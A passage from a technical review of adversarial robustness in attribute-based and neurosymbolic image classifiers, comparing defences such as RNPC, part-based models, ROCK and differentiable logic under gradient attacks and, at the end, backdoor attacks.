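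The reason is what Chen and Zhao call attack propagation. An attack on any one attribute also greatly reduced accuracy on the others. With a radius of 1, RNPC is guaranteed to correct only one wrong attribute, so an attack that spreads to a second can defeat it. Dietterich and Bakiri had identified the same condition for error-correcting codes, which work only if mistakes in different positions are relatively uncorrelated.

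Chen and Zhao attribute the spread to attributes that occur together. In GTSRB-Sub, a diamond is always white, so the colour network may have learned to rely on the diamond shape. This explanation seems incomplete, because the digits in MNIST-Add5 are even more closely linked and RNPC did well there. Another possible cause is that a sign's colour, shape and symbol overlap in the image, while each digit has its own area. A change to a few pixels could then cause errors in several networks at once.

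Chen and Zhao then trained the recogniser adversarially, using both clean and attacked images and choosing a random attribute to target in each attack. After this training, attacks on one attribute did much less damage to the others, and both NPC and RNPC outperformed CBM and DCR at every attack budget tested.

RNPC and adversarial training complement each other because RNPC depends on attributes failing separately, which adversarial training makes more likely. But CBM and DCR were trained without adversarial training, which may largely explain their deficit. A fair test would add an ordinary classifier with the same adversarial training.

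### Training on attacks against rules

Adversarial training can also use knowledge about attributes to choose its attacks. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attack rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They add small linear classifiers to a trained network to detect "red" and "octagonal" from its hidden layers. The attack looks for a change that makes these classifiers detect both properties while the network does not output "stop sign".

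To use PGD, the researchers need a degree of truth for the whole rule. They score "red and octagonal" as the smaller of the two confidences, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.7. Similar formulas score the rest of the rule, and PGD then lowers the rule's degree of truth.

They retrained five kinds of network on German signs, once with the rule attacks and once with ordinary PGD. On clean images, the networks trained with the rule attacks had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) equal to those of the PGD-trained networks or up to 0.02 higher. On PGD examples, their scores were lower for all five kinds of network, by 0.003 to 0.177.

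A control experiment suggests that the rules contributed little to the robustness these networks did gain. When the researchers reversed the attack so that it made images obey the rules more closely, retraining gave one network about the same protection against PGD and another network better protection.

The rules seemed more useful against shortcuts. The researchers pasted a small coloured rectangle that indicated the class into the training images, which made most of the networks do badly on ordinary signs. Both kinds of retraining corrected most of this, and retraining with rule attacks did up to 0.02 better than retraining with PGD.

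The PGD scores are suspiciously high. Several retrained networks scored above 0.9 at a budget of 0.3, which is about 76/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gürel and colleagues' best adversarially trained network had only 29% accuracy at a budget of 32/255. Dankworth and colleagues may have generated the PGD examples on the original networks and reused them on the retrained ones, which would make the test much easier.

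### Attacks on several attributes at once

Real attackers have no reason to target only one attribute. When Chen and Zhao attacked two digits of MNIST-Add5, RNPC was still 37 points ahead of the best other model. Its lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded the radius. As with KEMLP's detectors, an L∞ budget makes it easy to attack several parts of a picture at once.

Even these attacks made each digit wrong in any way possible, without aiming at a particular class, and three random wrong digits will rarely match another class. An attacker who steered all three towards the digits of one wrong class would do more damage. This should be straightforward because RNPC's final score consists of sums and products, which let PGD follow gradients through it to raise the score of a wrong class. Chen and Zhao attacked only the recogniser, so the 80% figure is an upper bound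 on robust accuracy.

An older defence shows how much this can matter. It gave each class a string of bits, kept the strings far apart in Hamming distance, and trained networks to predict the bits. It cut an attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 29% in the original tests. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) then introduced an attack that repeatedly finds the predicted bit furthest from its target value and pushes it towards that value. At its strongest setting, the attack produced the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 93.3% of German traffic signs, even though a separate network predicted each bit. A standard attack with minimal adjustments had succeeded on 42.3% of the signs. The new attack typically changed each pixel value in the signs by about three brightness levels.

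The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke also included one of this type. A large distance between classes therefore gives little protection if an attacker can change many outputs together.

### Signs that differ in one attribute

In many real tasks, the classes don't even have enough distance between their attributes. In the full German dataset, the signs for 30 and 80 km/h are both red circles with text and differ only in the number, so the smallest distance is 1 and the radius is 0. An attack that changes "30" to "80" produces the correct attributes of another real sign, so RNPC has no error to detect.

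Dietterich and Bakiri explain why this is common when each position in a code has a meaning. People often add a feature just to separate two classes, which then differ in nothing else. Arbitrary bit strings can be much further apart. With 15 bits, Dietterich and Bakiri gave the codes for ten digits a minimum distance of 7, enough to correct three mistakes, but nobody could read those bits as a description of the picture.

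Chen and Zhao suggest repeating an attribute to increase the distance. If the system recognised the number three times, the signs for 30 and 80 would be three steps apart. But an attack that fools one copy would probably fool the others too. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) similarly notes that classifiers in a code tend to make the same mistakes if they learn the same division of the classes.

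They also suggest adding new attributes that carry more information. This could help distinguish signs that differ in ways the current attributes leave out. It can't help much with speed limits, because a 30 sign and an 80 sign differ only in their first digit.

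## Part labels and differentiable logic: two further comparisons

Neither Gürel and colleagues' rules for traffic signs (KEMLP) nor Chen and Zhao's attribute circuits (RNPC) has been tested alongside an adversarially trained classifier under a strong gradient attack on the whole system. Models that recognise an object from its parts allow that comparison, because gradients can pass through every component. Labels for object parts raised clean accuracy by up to 15 points on small datasets, at about equal robust accuracy, but the gain on the full ImageNet dataset was one point or less. Differentiable logic, which lets a network train through hand-written rules, made models harder to attack on arithmetic tasks but not on most others.

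### Recognising an object from its parts

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a two-stage model. A segmentation network first assigns each pixel to a part, such as the head or tail of a four-legged animal, or to the background. A very small classifier then classifies the object from the resulting map alone. In one version, the classifier receives only five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width.

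Both stages train together on attacked images. With x′ for the attacked image and c for a weight between 0 and 1, the loss is

(1 − c) · L_class(x′) + c · L_parts(x′)

The attack itself maximises only the classification loss, since the attacker wants a wrong label and has no interest in the map.

The researchers used three datasets with part labels. They sorted the 24,095 pictures in Part-ImageNet into 11 broad classes, such as "reptile". They cropped 29,728 people and vehicles from Cityscapes street scenes for the models to tell apart, and took 3,662 pictures in five classes from PASCAL-Part. The baseline was a ResNet-50 of nearly the same size, with the same adversarial training at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

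| Dataset | Training | ResNet-50 | Part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet | PGD | 74.7% / 37.7% | 86.5% / 39.2% |
| Part-ImageNet | TRADES | 90.6% / 7.7% | 90.8% / 24.1% |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 79.5% / 68.4% | 94.2% / 69.9% |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7% / 52.5% | 97.1% / 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part | PGD | 47.1% / 37.8% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2% / 12.6% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

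With PGD training, the part model has 5 to 15 points more clean accuracy than the baseline and slightly more robust accuracy. For TRADES, Sitawarin and colleagues chose a low β that kept the baseline's clean accuracy high but left it with little robustness on two of the datasets. A middle setting on Part-ImageNet gives a more informative comparison. At about 85.5% clean accuracy, the ResNet-50 has 27.1% robust accuracy and the part model has 39.0%.

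The PASCAL-Part results are the least reliable. In a second comparison, Sitawarin and colleagues report 54.0% clean accuracy for the PGD-trained baseline and 77.3% for a part model, a gap of 23 points instead of five.

The part model still needs adversarial training. After standard training, it has 95.4% clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet but, like an ordinary network, 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training lowers its clean accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 18 for the ResNet-50.

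These robust accuracies are more trustworthy than KEMLP's because the attacks follow gradients through both stages. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried attacks that fooled the segmentation network first, but none lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

### What the part labels contribute

Some of the gain could come from the two-stage design rather than the labels. To find out, Sitawarin and colleagues trained a second version of the model, whose classifier reads a 4 × 4 summary of the map, with different kinds of label on Part-ImageNet:

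| Model and labels | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class labels only | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two-stage model, class labels only | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Two-stage model, outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Two-stage model, outlines of parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The small gain in robust accuracy comes from the design, and the labels raise only clean accuracy. Outlines of whole objects provide about three-quarters of the labels' benefit, so the network seems to gain more from learning where the object is than from learning how it divides into parts. Recognizing broad classes such as "reptile" may not require much detail about parts.

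*Feature Averaging* (2024), a theoretical study of why gradient descent produces fragile networks, also finds that more detailed labels improve robust classification.

### Rules about which parts touch

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the small classifier with rules. Their system, ROCK, also starts by assigning pixels to parts. For each candidate category, it keeps the largest connected region of each part and checks which regions touch. A bird's head, for example, should touch its torso. The score for a category is

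Σ over rules r of wᵣ · [r holds] · Pᵣ

where Pᵣ is the total confidence of the pixels in the two parts. The weight wᵣ reflects how often the two parts touch in the training pictures, so a link that is often hidden counts for less.

On 125 categories from PartImageNet, ROCK without adversarial training has only 9.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 3.5% for a ResNet-50. With adversarial training, ROCK's advantage depends on the recipe. After plain PGD training, ROCK leads the ResNet-50 by 2.0 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. After a stronger recipe based on TRADES, the ResNet-50 has 52.6% clean and 11.5% robust accuracy, and ROCK has 54.5% and 17.3%.

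The check for whether two regions touch gives a yes-or-no answer, so it has no usable gradient. Li and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks. Four push the segmentation towards wrong parts, and the fifth ignores the check and lowers the rest of the score. They reported the lowest accuracy from any of the five, and gave AutoAttack the gradients of the strongest one. Attacks that only query the model lowered accuracy less, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

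The contribution of the rules is harder to establish. In tests on ten PASCAL categories without adversarial training, a version that summed the parts' confidence had 19.4% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, and adding the rules raised this to 27.5%. But the attack had exact gradients for the version without rules and only approximate ones for the version with them, so a weaker attack may account for part of the eight-point gain. Some of the same researchers later warned that the step without a gradient could have made ROCK look more robust than it is. The rules lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 81.1%.

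ROCK does not prevent adversarial training from reducing accuracy in fog. With standard training, ROCK recognised 32.7% of foggy pictures and the ResNet-50 recognised 24.8%. After adversarial training, they recognised 3.1% and 3.0% respectively. The results for low-contrast pictures were similar, so the losses on German traffic signs were not limited to signs or to one old network.

### The cost of part labels and the result on ImageNet

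That warning about ROCK comes from *PartImageNet++ Dataset* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who labelled parts in 100 pictures from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on 91,000 new pictures, or roughly five minutes per picture, and the other 9,000 came from an earlier dataset. The researchers used the list of parts in Wikidata, a public database, when it had a clear one, as it did for a hammer. For other categories they asked volunteers, who suggested, for example, adding horns to the parts of a ram. Inspectors checked samples of the results.

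Less detailed part labels can work nearly as well as outlines. On Part-ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues found that replacing the outlines with boxes around each part lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, and using only the centre of each part lowered it by 3.0. They also found that a segmentation network trained on a tenth of the part labels could generate the rest with almost no loss.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues likewise had a network label the remaining 1.2 million training pictures. They attached small extra layers to a ResNet-50 and trained these layers to predict the parts from its internal features during adversarial training at 4/255. They removed the layers afterwards, so the finished model is an ordinary network and AutoAttack is a suitable test.

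| Training on ImageNet | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| With part labels, extra layers | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| With part labels, two-stage model | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| With hand-made part labels only, extra layers | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

The best version gains 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.0 point of robust accuracy. With 10,000 test pictures, each robust accuracy at 4/255 has a margin of error of about one point, which is about as large as the gain, but accuracy also rose under two other kinds of attack. The two-stage design, which had gained 11 or 12 points of clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet, gains 0.2 points here. Using only the hand-made part labels made the model worse, perhaps because it overfitted the pictures that had them.

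Several differences could explain why the benefit nearly disappears. ImageNet has about 50 times as many pictures as Part-ImageNet, so an ordinary network may already learn most of what it would gain from part labels. That would fit the evidence that limited data causes much of the accuracy loss. ImageNet's categories are also much narrower, and two breeds of dog, for example, have the same parts. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

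Li and colleagues also tested their method on the 11 broad classes, after training at 8/255. It reached 91.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy, compared with 85.6% and 39.4% for one of Sitawarin and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues note that the training data differ too much for a fair comparison. Their method's higher accuracy could come entirely from training on more images.

### Training a network through a logic program

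ROCK applies its rules to the output of a network trained without them, whereas differentiable logic includes the rules in training. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested this second approach in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, using Scallop, a language for logic programs that work with probabilities. In a neurosymbolic system, a network supplies symbols, such as digits, and a program applies logical rules to them.

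Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits and the training label gives only the sum. The network gives the first digit a 90% probability of being 3 and a 10% probability of being 8, and gives the second a 100% probability of being 4. The program then gives 7 a probability of 90% and 12 a probability of 10%. If the label is 12, the gradient passes back through the addition and raises the probability that the first digit is 8. The network can thus learn to read digits without labels for individual digits. To save computation, Scallop uses only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer.

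Richards and colleagues compared each neurosymbolic model with a neural one that used the same type of base network but had to learn the reasoning too. They attacked both using PGD with full access to the network and the program. The budget was 0.03 (about 8/255) for most images, 2/255 for leaves and 0.001 for sound recordings. "Attack success" is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes, so a model with 80% clean accuracy and 25% attack success has 60% robust accuracy. The figures for logic use k = 3.

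| Task | Clean, neural | Clean, logic | Attack success, neural | Attack success, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Add 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Add 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
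| Pathfinder (connected dots) | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

Logic helped on all the arithmetic tasks. Counting is the fairest example, because the two models have nearly equal clean accuracy, whereas the neural model never learned to add five digits properly. The attack success rates for addition also suggest why logic helps. If an attack made the network misread each digit 2.2% of the time, independently, it would spoil 4.4% of sums of two digits, 6.5% of sums of three and 10.5% of sums of five. These are almost exactly the measured rates. The program therefore seems to add no weakness of its own, while the neural model's learned arithmetic gives the attacker something else to exploit. (The attack was mild, since the usual budget for handwritten digits is at least three times as large.)

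Exact rules can also make up for missing data. With 5% of the training data, the model with logic added three digits correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the neural model. On CIFAR-10, also with 5% of the data, the model with logic did worse than the neural model, with a clean accuracy of 30.1% compared with 41.1%.

For CIFAR-10, Richards and colleagues described the ten classes with 11 properties. In their scheme, a dog is an animal and a mammal, a cat is the same but with retractable claws, and a truck is a car with a trailer. Many pairs of classes therefore differ in only one property, which is also why RNPC fails on speed limits. Retractable claws are also rarely visible in a 32 × 32 picture. Robust accuracy was 2.2% for the neural model and 4.1% with logic, so both misclassified nearly all images under attack.

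The leaf task used visible properties (shape, margin and texture), yet differentiable logic lowered clean accuracy, and it lowered robust accuracy from 34.5% to 24.1%. The logic also made the speech model, which identified words from their sounds, easier to attack.

None of these models were adversarially trained, so the experiments do not show whether logic would improve robustness more than adversarial training does, or improve it further when the two are combined. No study from 2026 seems to have compared adversarial training with a logic-based defence under the same adaptive attack. The closest is the ImageNet comparison, which tests part labels rather than rules.

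### Right answers from the wrong symbols

On Pathfinder, adding a logic program made the model much more vulnerable to attack without changing its clean accuracy. The task is to decide whether a line connects two dots in a 32 × 32 picture. The network estimates which of the 1,024 pixels are dots and which of the 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels are connected, and the program then looks for a path between the dots.

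When Richards and colleagues plotted these estimates, the plots did not match the pictures. The network had produced the same circuit in the same place for every picture, switching one dot on or off to make the program answer "yes" or "no". The program applied its logic correctly, but to symbols unrelated to the actual dots and lines.

This is a symbolic shortcut, also called a reasoning shortcut. It can arise because training checks only the final answer. If the task were to say whether the sum of two digits is even, a network that read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 would always be right, so the loss would not correct it. Part labels reduce this risk because they penalise a wrong map even when the final class is right.

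A shortcut like the one on Pathfinder should be easy to attack, since changing one dot changes the answer. This may explain the 99% attack success, but the link is untested because every Pathfinder model with logic took a shortcut, leaving no model with correct symbols for comparison. Inspecting the symbols revealed the problem when clean accuracy did not, which is an advantage over a purely neural model.

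### Wrong answers that satisfy the rules

Even with correct symbols, rules can reject only answers that break them. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, unlike an Lp-bounded attack, the attacker alters some of the training data (10% in this study) so that the trained model gives a wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image.

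In one task, the model multiplies a handwritten digit by a known number that the attacker cannot alter. No two digits have the product 13, so a backdoor aimed at 13 never worked against the model with logic, but one kind of trigger succeeded 89% of the time against the neural model. A backdoor aimed at 0 worked more than 90% of the time against both models with all three effective triggers, because reading the digit as 0 gives 0 whatever the other number is. For a backdoor aimed at 24, if the trigger makes the network read every digit as 8, the product is 24 only when the known number is 3, about a tenth of the time. The success rate was at most 10%.

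In a driving task, logic completely blocked the contradictory output "forward and stop" but barely hindered a backdoor aimed at "forward". With a patch as the trigger, that backdoor succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the neural model.

The rules gave much less protection against backdoors meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one. With a patch as the trigger, these backdoors succeeded on addition 93% of the time with logic and 98% without it. Multiplication was an exception for some triggers, apparently because its many possible answers made a consistent wrong mapping harder to learn. Corallo and colleagues did not test Lp attacks, but the same limit should apply to them, because an attacker who can turn one valid set of symbols into another does not violate the rules.
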